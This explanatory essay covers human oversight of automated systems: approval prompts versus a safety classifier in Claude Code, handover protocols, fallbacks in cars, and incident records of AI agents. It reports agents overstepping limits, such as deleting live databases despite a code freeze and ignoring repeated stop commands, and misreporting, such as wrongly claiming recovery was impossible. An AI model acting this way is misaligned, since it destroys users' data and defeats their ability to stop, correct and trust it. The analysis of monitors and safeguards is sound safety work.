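Software developers face the same problem with coding agents. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with a classifier, an AI model that checks each risky action and blocks the dangerous ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return.

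Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the classifier with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional software testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

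The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The published figures are enough to fill in the overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so they were least useful where a second check was needed.

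Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is what the research on rare targets and hospital alerts would predict, although tiredness may have contributed too.

Records of real use support this. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts for single actions. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents, so they do object when a request gives them something to think about. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks off.

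Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions.

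### How much the experiment proves

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A developer who sees the name of her own company's database in a prompt might stop and read it. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because its agents are more useful when they can work for hours without interruption. It reports that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

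These are good reasons to want an independent study of developers working on their own code. But even if those developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

The classifier's own figure is less certain, because the test used clearly dangerous commands and real mistakes can be subtler. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its success does not come from blocking everything.

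In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The best argument for keeping human approval of high-stakes changes is that a classifier can only infer what the user meant, while the user knows. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems.

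That advice will work only if the important prompt does not follow fifty trivial ones. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier with the error rates from the earlier post decides which ones a person sees. The person would get about 480 prompts instead of 100,000, and 83 of them, or 17 per cent, would be for dangerous actions. The laboratory research suggests that people would check these prompts more carefully. But the other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt, so actions that could do severe, permanent harm should go to a person even when the classifier labels them safe.

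### Choosing how often and how to ask

No study has established a safe number of requests. The best approach is to remove those that don't need a decision. An agent can read files or edit a recoverable copy without asking, and a classifier can handle most of the rest. The trigger rule for handing over should weigh the harm of interrupting people, including that each prompt makes them less attentive to the next. If people approve nearly everything, designers should look at what they are approving. They may find a type of request they can drop, like the duplicate-drug alerts, or a dangerous one that people are approving without checking.

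Designers should reserve the most urgent signal for cases where someone must act. In a car, that signal should combine sound and vibration with a short visual message near the driver's view of the road. In software, a request to delete a live database should look different from a request to install a package, and it should state the consequence in plain words. "This permanently deletes 40,000 customer records" is easier to judge than the command that does it. The hospital comparisons support ranking requests by severity, but the advice on wording is inferred from how people read prompts, not from an experiment.

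The agent should group related steps into one plan that the person can approve before work starts. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Grouping can hide a harmful step among twenty routine ones, so any step that is hard to undo needs its own request when the agent reaches it. Approval should cover only what the plan listed. If a user approved edits to twelve files and the agent then wants to publish them on a public website, it has to ask again.

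## Passing on the situation along with the controls

A person who responds to a takeover request still has to find out what has happened. Otherwise they have to guess what to do, because the same symptom can call for different actions. Suppose a coding agent stops at a failing test. If the agent broke the program, the person should repair the program. If the agent changed the test by mistake, the person should restore the test, because changing the program to pass it would add a second fault.

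A driver can learn much of what matters by looking at the road. Nobody can look at an hour of an agent's work in the same way, so the agent's supervisor needs a briefing. It should contain:

- the goal, including any limits the user set
- the present state, including anything still running
- what the agent has tried and what happened, so that the person doesn't repeat a failed fix or rely on a doubtful one
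- what is uncertain or unchecked
- what has to happen next, and by when

### The five parts of I-PASS

Hospital staff hand over patients at every change of shift. The best-tested protocol for these handovers is I-PASS, named for the initials of its five parts. The example below is invented.

| Part | What the doctors say about a child with asthma |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "She's the patient I'm most worried about tonight." |
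| Patient summary | "She's six and came in this morning with a severe attack. She has been breathing better on oxygen since noon." |
| Action list | "Check her breathing every two hours, and read her blood test at ten." |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | "She may tire overnight. If she needs more oxygen, call intensive care." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions. |

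According to *I-PASS handover system* (Shahian, 2021), doctors often covered the first three parts before I-PASS existed, but they did not usually plan for problems or repeat the information back. Repeating it back exposes misunderstandings while the departing doctor is still there to correct them. Pilots do something similar aloud when they hand over the controls, but they confirm only who is flying.

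### Does I-PASS prevent harm?

The main evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), in which Starmer, Spector and colleagues compared error rates before and after resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) adopted I-PASS. The study covered 10,740 admissions across nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
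|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and the harm they caused fell by 30 per cent. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors, the most common type, barely changed. Spoken handoffs still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so other improvements during the same period could explain some of the change. Harm not caused by errors stayed about the same, which suggests that the patients had not become easier to treat. This doesn't rule out the effect of another safety campaign, which would also have reduced only preventable harm. The nurses who collected the reports knew which period they were in, although the physicians who classified the incidents did not. Three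 of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors, even though their handoffs improved too.

The hospitals also adopted much more than the five headings. Residents attended a workshop and practised in simulations, senior doctors observed their handoffs and gave feedback, and posters promoted the programme. Residents may have taken more care because someone was watching. Starmer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which parts of the programme mattered most. A software team that copies only the headings is therefore relying on something the study did not test separately.

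Later studies also found that I-PASS improves the handoffs themselves. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) followed the program's introduction in 32 hospitals, for adults as well as children. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20 to 66 per cent. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine elements of written handoffs were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly.

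The evidence on harm is more mixed. In the 32 hospitals, residents reported 47 per cent fewer cases of harm from poor handoffs. But the residents knew about the programme, only 59 per cent of the surveys came back, and outside coaches supported every hospital. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that teaches I-PASS, though the company did not exist when they designed the study and an independent team analysed the data.

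Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Shahian discusses a trial in six Argentine children's intensive care units, where handoffs improved but the rate of preventable harm was the same with and without I-PASS. The results were consistent with anything from a 26 per cent reduction in harm to a 34 per cent increase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In another trial, in eight intensive care units, clinicians felt unprepared after 7.2 per cent of handoffs, down from 10.2 per cent, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner.

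Shahian points out that only studies by the developers of I-PASS have shown better outcomes for patients. He still recommends it because it costs little and has few known drawbacks, and he notes that it may show less benefit in intensive care units that are already careful. This seems enough reason to adopt I-PASS, but not to promise that it will reduce harm by 30 per cent.

All of this evidence comes from handovers between people. The incoming doctor has the same training as the departing one, expects the handover and can ask questions. An agent's user may have none of the relevant training and may have forgotten that the task was running. I-PASS is still a good source of headings for an agent's briefing, but its error rates do not apply to handovers from agents to users.

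### Handoff notes written by language models

An agent will usually write its own handover briefing, so it matters how well language models summarise a complicated situation. Doctors have compared notes written by models with notes written by their colleagues.

Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, tested model-written notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Three emergency physicians rated notes for 50 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while physician-written notes scored 4.36 and 4.50. Invented facts were rare and posed little danger. Missing information and faulty reasoning were more serious. The reviewers thought missing information could cause significant harm in 9 per cent of ratings, and faulty reasoning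 in 7 per cent. No physician-written note received such a rating for either fault.

The model was a small version of Llama 2, which is now very old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting lesson concerns automatic scoring, which compares a note's wording with its sources and with a reference note. It ranked the model's notes above the physicians'. Developers who test an agent's briefings only with such scores could overrate them in the same way.

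Newer results are better but still mixed. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a blinded comparison of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital in April 2025. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85 per cent of the model's summaries and 96 per cent of the physicians'.

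In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries of 99 patients without knowing who had written them. Summaries by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.40 for those by physicians, and also scored higher for completeness and usefulness. However, the reviewers saw only the records that the model had worked from, so a physician's summary could look inaccurate if it included something learned from the patient that was not in those records. Hartman and colleagues noticed that physicians' notes often contained such knowledge, which a model may miss even when it summarises the record well.

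Having a person check the draft helps, but how much depends on the person. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 model-written drafts, which found six omissions and one record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in. The omissions may have mattered less, since physicians writing without the model left out the same items 58 per cent of the time.

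A briefing should also state outright what the agent does not know, because readers may not notice a hedge. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) asked models to find uncertain statements in simulated handovers between nurses. On a measure combining accuracy and coverage, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 out of 1 for plain admissions such as "I don't know his allergies", but only 0.41 when the task also included vague phrases such as "seems okay". Two experienced nurses agreed only slightly more often than chance on which passages were uncertain in this broader sense.

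### What an agent should hand over

The models in these medical studies summarised other people's work, whereas an agent that hands over a failed task has to describe its own work, including its mistakes.

Xu proposes a context package that contains the full log, the user's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when it failed. It comes with a short explanation of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. These are sensible basics, but unlike I-PASS, the package includes no plan for what might go wrong next and no check that the receiver has understood. It also has no deadline. Xu's test did not measure whether the package helped anyone.

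The person also needs to know whether the agent has stopped. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified takeover controls as one of six design patterns that regulators could require. It notes that these controls work well only if the system properly aborts, finishes or undoes actions already under way. The briefing should list those actions and what will happen to each. The study did not test how these designs affect users.

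The greatest danger is that the agent's account is wrong. An agent writes its summary from the same information it used for the task, so a false belief that caused the failure can also end up in the briefing. The agent that wrongly reported a missing login setup would probably have passed that claim on to whoever took over. After the Replit agent deleted a live database, it wrongly said recovery was impossible, which could have led its user to give up on the data. The agent's visible reasoning is not a reliable check, because it may not reflect what produced its actions.

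The briefing should therefore include evidence that comes from a source other than the agent. For code, the most useful item is a diff, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. If the agent says it fixed a bug but the diff shows that it deleted the failing test, the person can see the problem without reading the whole log. Test results should come from a fresh run that the system starts at the handover, since an agent can report an old result or only the tests that passed. For actions outside the code, such as sending emails or changing a database, the person needs the log kept by the system that carried them out.

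A diff does not show why the agent made a change, and passing tests show only that the program does what the tests check. The person still needs the agent's explanation, but can compare it with the diff and test results before acting on it.

### Two briefings for the same stalled migration

In this invented example, an agent is copying 600,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in 60 batches. It stops partway through and leaves this message for an engineer:

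"The migration is about 60 per cent complete. I fixed some phone number formatting issues, but batch 37 has failed a length check. Please review and restart."

The engineer might turn off the length check and restart the copying. A better briefing shows why that would be a mistake:

| Item | Briefing |
|---|---|
| Goal | Copy all 600,000 records without changing any customer's details. The old database shuts down at 18:00 today. |
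| Present state | 36 of 60 batches are in the new database. Batch 37 failed at 14:10. Nothing is running. The website still uses the old database, so customers have not noticed anything. |
| What I tried | The new database rejects phone numbers without a country code. In batch 36, I added the British code to 180 numbers, without asking. In batch 37, the same change made some numbers too long, so they are probably not British. |
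| What I don't know | Which countries the 180 customers in batch 36 live in, and how many numbers in batches 38 to 60 lack a code. |
| Next, and by when | Decide what to do about the missing codes. Copying takes two more hours, so it must restart by 16:00. If it can't, ask the database team to delay the shutdown. |
| Evidence | The database's error log, and a list of the 180 numbers before and after my change. |

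The only arguably false word in the short message is "resolved". It hides the agent's own error, a guess that may have put wrong phone numbers in the new database. With the length check off, the script would keep adding the British code to foreign numbers in the remaining batches. The list of changed numbers, if the system produced it automatically, would reveal the problem even if the agent still believed its guess was right.

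### Briefing the agent at hand-back

When the person returns the task, the agent is now the one with outdated information. At Nagoya, the autopilots came on in go-around mode and commanded a climb while the crew were trying to land. An agent can work against the person in the same way if its instructions and working notes still describe the task as it was before the person took over.

Suppose the engineer corrects the 180 numbers by hand, using billing records. She then changes the script to leave a phone number blank if the country code is missing, because customer service will contact those customers later. She also gets the shutdown postponed by a day. If she tells the agent only "Fixed, carry on", it may copy batch 36 again to be safe and erase her corrections. It may also treat the blank numbers as a fault and go back to adding the British code, since its original instructions were to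 copy every record in full.

The engineer needs to tell the agent what she changed and why, what it must leave alone, and how the goal and deadline have changed. A diff can show her changes automatically, but only she can say that the blanks are deliberate. She should also correct any of the agent's notes that still describe the British code as a solution.

Before the agent regains permission to make changes, it should reread the current script and records, then state its next step and what it will not touch. This follows the last part of I-PASS, although none of the hospital studies tested it on software. An agent can repeat an instruction correctly and still violate it later, so the engineer should also make batch 36 read-only.

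## When nobody takes over, or a stop command fails

A good briefing doesn't help if nobody reads it, so a machine that gets no response needs a fallback it can carry out alone. Sometimes a person does respond but the machine keeps going anyway, so people also need another way to stop it and a way to undo what it has done.

### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Works for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
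| Continue with reduced function | A drone that loses one sensor and can fly home on the others | A drone that needs the lost sensor to land |
| Slow down | A car in fog on a quiet road | A car with fast traffic close behind |
| Stop in place | A car in a traffic jam | A car in a clear motorway lane at night |
| Move to a safe place | A car next to an empty hard shoulder | A car that can't see what is coming up beside it |
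| Undo | An agent that edited files and kept the old versions | An agent that has sent emails |

The same fallback can be safe in one place and deadly in another. When a car stops in a traffic jam, the drivers behind it are already braking. But at 65 mph, a driver who first sees a stationary car 150 metres ahead has about five seconds before hitting it.

The best fallback for a software agent depends partly on the stage of the task. Suppose an agent takes a website offline, updates it and puts it back. The website stays online if the agent pauses before it starts, but if it pauses halfway through, customers have no website until somebody returns. Restoring the old version would then be a better fallback. Designers should choose a fallback for each stage instead of assuming a pause is always safe.

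### How a car stops when the driver does not respond

UN Regulation 157, published by UNECE (the UN's economic commission for Europe), calls its fallback the minimum risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill unless the driver takes over before it stops. It must aim to stop where the risk is lowest, given conditions such as the traffic, the weather and any faults in the car.

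If the car can change lanes, it may cross to the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that the amendment raising the speed limit to 130 km/h also added the lane-change provisions. Combining the two changes is sensible because stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a fast road.

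The car may still have to stop in its lane if the traffic is too heavy or the sensors it needs have failed. It normally has to wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. It should avoid making an approaching driver brake harder than 3.7 m/s². The figure for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s², so the regulation allows slightly more disturbance to other drivers to get the car out of the way.

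If the driver falls asleep, the car may take up to 30 seconds to detect that they are unavailable, then warn them for up to 15 seconds before requesting a takeover. It then takes about 19 more seconds to wait for a response and brake from 130 km/h. The car could therefore travel for more than a minute and over two kilometres with nobody able to take over, and it has to handle whatever happens on the road in that time.

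After stopping, the car must keep its hazard lights on and must not move again without input from a person. If the driver is unconscious, the car stays there until someone arrives.

### Two Teslas that stopped in live lanes

In August 2026, the news site Electrek linked Tesla's driver assistance to two fatal crashes in which a car had stopped on a motorway. The first happened in Florida at about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, a 2020 Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

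The other crash happened in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am on 31 October 2025. A pickup hit another stationary 2020 Model 3 from behind and killed the Tesla's driver, according to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026). The weather was clear, and Tesla reported no unusual road conditions.

Carmakers must tell the US road safety regulator about certain crashes in which partial automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Electrek matched both crashes to Tesla's reports, using details such as the place, the car model and, for the Florida crash, the time. In each report, Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" and gave the car's speed as 0 mph, but blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was on a road the system was designed for. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according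 to Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

The public records therefore do not show why either car stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, a known problem called phantom braking. The driver may have fallen ill or stopped the car deliberately. The records also do not show which of Tesla's two systems, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, was active. Electrek says it does not know that driver assistance caused the Florida death.

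The cars may also have been carrying out their fallback. According to Gizmodo Australia, an older edition of Tesla's manual said that if the driver was unresponsive, the car would sound a chime, turn on its hazard lights and stop in its lane. Later software may behave differently. OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026) describes a Tesla that pulled over when its driver lost consciousness. OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026) describes one that stopped on the highway when its driver fell asleep. Both reports are short AI-generated summaries, so they are weak evidence of how the cars behaved.

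The two deaths show how dangerous a stationary car can be, but not whether Tesla's fallback works badly. To judge that, investigators would need to know whether the car asked the driver to take over, what made it stop, how long it stood there and whether its hazard lights were on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redactions also limit what the public can learn about three further crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request.

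### Who is responsible after an unanswered request?

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out when a person becomes criminally responsible for a car that has been driving itself. Its rules apply only to cars the government has authorised as self-driving, so a driver using partial automation remains responsible throughout.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), calls the person in a position to take control the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence arising from the way it drives. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is primarily responsible instead. Every authorised car must have such an entity.

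The user loses this immunity once the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out, whether or not they have touched the controls. If they take over in time, they remain immune for the results of what the car did earlier, as long as they then drive as carefully as a competent driver could in the circumstances. For example, a driver who gets control one second before a crash may have had no chance to prevent it.

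An exception applies when the car handles the missed request badly. Suppose a driver sleeps through a request, and the car stops in the fast lane although it could have reached an empty hard shoulder. Cars must be able to deal safely with a user who does not take over, and the user keeps their immunity if the offence results from a breach of that requirement.

The burden of proof depends on which protection the user relies on. To claim the ordinary immunity, they must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for responding had not run out. To rely on the exception, they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The car's records of the request and its own behaviour could decide the outcome in either case. If a manufacturer could withhold those records, as Tesla has withheld details from the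 public, either protection would be much harder to use.

A user who voluntarily leaves a stopped car also loses immunity for offences arising from where it was left. All these rules concern criminal liability, so they do not determine who pays compensation.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but its official online text marks some provisions as prospective, which usually means they are not yet in force. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The immunity applies only in an authorised car, so it probably does not protect any ordinary driver yet.

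### What incident records show about agents

The Act does not cover software agents, but people have already had trouble stopping them and repairing the damage they cause. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

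They then excluded 255 candidates that did not involve a real agent, caused no actual harm, or had nothing to do with the interaction between agent and person, which left 695 incidents. To see what the search had missed, they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked out and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones.

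Two researchers developed 12 types of failure from the incidents. They coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent led the work. This gave 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. When both researchers coded the same 139 incidents, their agreement on the types of failure was between 0.74 and 0.93, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Three of the types concern stopping and undoing:

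| Type of failure | What went wrong | All incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | People could see the problem, but too late to stop the action | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it did not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |

These counts cover only published incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail in use. A company that catches a mistake internally has little reason to publicise it, and journalists prefer dramatic cases. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so some differences between the groups may come from newer products.

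It still makes sense that cases where nobody took over are concentrated at high autonomy, because an agent working alone can finish a harmful action before anyone looks. Failed stops are spread more evenly across autonomy levels, and many of those at low autonomy involved chatbots that kept doing something after a user had objected.

### Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw

Wang and colleagues summarise three cases from press reports and incident databases. The summaries leave out many technical details, but each shows a different way a person can lose control.

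Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had ordered a freeze on code changes and other actions. The founder learned of the deletion only afterwards. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and the system that ran the agent's commands evidently did not enforce it.

PocketOS lost its live database even faster. A coding agent in Cursor was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent used an access token for Railway, the hosting service. Someone had issued the token for managing domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. The agent deleted the database and all the backups stored at the same level in about nine seconds, too fast for any supervisor to step in.

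In the third case, a person was watching and had time to react. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent built on OpenClaw begin deleting the emails in her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

The summary does not explain why her commands failed. Some agents read new messages only between steps, and a model can misjudge how an order to stop relates to its original task. A stop command sent as a chat message can fail for either reason.

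### A stop that works

The damage an agent does before it stops is roughly

harmful actions = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes five emails a second, and its user needs 20 seconds to notice and another 10 to stop it. It will delete 150 emails. A stop button that works in one second reduces this only to 105, because the user still needs 20 seconds to notice. If the system also limits the agent to one deletion every two seconds, the loss falls to about 10, but clearing 10,000 old emails would take five and a half hours instead of 33 minutes.

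The stop control should act directly on the system that runs the agent, not through the conversation. When someone presses it, the system should refuse new actions, cancel queued ones and withdraw the agent's access to accounts. The control should work from a phone and from the computer where the agent runs. Clearing the queue matters because an agent's orders can still be carried out after it stops. Wang and colleagues mention an Australian telecoms company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software would not have recalled technicians already on the road.

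A separate stop control takes engineering work, and the company has to test it on every service the agent can use. People will press it by mistake and leave work half finished. An attacker with access to it could halt the company's agents, so it needs protection that does not slow down its owner in an emergency.

The system also needs a rule for whether to abort, finish or undo actions already under way, the problem Feng and colleagues raised. The right choice depends on the action. A web search can end at once, but an agent moving files between two disks should finish the current file or put it back. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an interruption leaves the old data intact.

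Someone has to make this choice for every tool the agent uses, which is tedious. Letting steps finish delays the stop, and a long transaction can block other users from changing the same data. The briefing after a stop should also flag any action whose outcome the system could not determine. Otherwise the person taking over may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

### Limiting and undoing the damage

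Narrower permissions would have saved the PocketOS database, even without a better stop control, because a token limited to domain names cannot delete data. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is just one request that the agent weighs against others. Narrow permissions take developers more time to set up, and the agent will sometimes halt because it lacks a permission it needs for the task. People then tend to grant broad access to avoid the next interruption, so a permission that expires with the task is safer.

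A recovery period for deleted data protects people only if the agent cannot shorten it and it applies to every method of deletion. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Delayed deletion requires more storage. A company that deletes 1 per cent of its data each day and keeps the deleted data for 30 days needs about 30 per cent more space. The company also keeps confidential data for longer, which may conflict with a customer's request for erasure. A person can approve immediate deletion in those cases.

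Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials give it no access, and staff need to practise restoring them. A backup that has never been restored may be incomplete or unreadable. Practising on a separate machine also shows how long recovery takes and how much recent work is lost, which can be a whole day's with nightly backups. This takes staff time and a second system, but a team that has recently restored its database has good reason to doubt an agent that calls recovery impossible, as Replit's agent did.

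An agent's actions are much harder to undo when they affect other people. One agent was testing what it could do with a gym's booking system when it removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. A backup of the agent's own files would not have helped, so the agent should have needed permission before changing anyone else's booking.

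## Keeping the person attentive while the machine works

A fallback protects people when a machine signals for help and nobody responds. But a car with partial automation can drive straight at something it has not detected, without alerting the driver. Safety then depends on whether the driver is already watching the road.

### Why people stop watching

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more submarines the longer they stayed on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that people missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

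It is harder to stay attentive to a reliable machine. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants did two tasks by hand while watching an automated engine monitor. They caught far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Participants who had only the monitor to watch did much better. People seem to give their attention to the work that needs it, which is sensible but means they can miss the machine's failures.

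Rare hazards are also easy to miss, like the rare targets in laboratory searches. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people often needed less than half a second of video to spot it. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 57 per cent of the hazards.

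Drivers who use partial automation every day are in the second situation. Ford says its BlueCruise system has covered a billion hands-free miles in five years (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Most of its drivers have probably never seen it fail to detect a stationary car.

### Two fatal BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways as long as they watch the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart.

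| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in roadworks) |
| Time the stopped car could have been in view | About 12 s | About 5 s at most |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 s | On the road for 1 s in total | On the windscreen throughout |
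| Ford driver's impairment | Police found no signs | Estimated blood alcohol 0.14–0.19 g/dL (legal standard 0.08), and cannabis |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the Ford driver was following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit road, and another motorist had just swerved around it. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, but thought alcohol might have contributed.

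In Philadelphia, a motorist had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help, and both drivers died when a Ford crashed into the stopped cars. The Ford driver may have had less than five seconds to see them, because another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash. At the speed limit, she would have had a clear view for up to 7.9 seconds.

The cars' automatic emergency brakes were switched on in both crashes but did not activate. Ford designed them to brake only when the camera and radar data together indicated a hazard with high confidence, and told investigators that a stationary car approached at night and at high speed would probably not meet that test. The cruise control was also designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because it might brake for a sign or a bridge. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle only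 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence.

Drivers using BlueCruise at high speed therefore most needed to watch for stationary vehicles, the hazard the system was least likely to brake for. The owner's manual did not say that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

### How brief glances reset the timer

A camera on the Mach-E's steering column follows the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, then brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

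The timer went back to zero whenever the camera detected a look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. The record of the last five seconds in San Antonio shows the effect:

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Timer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
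| Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

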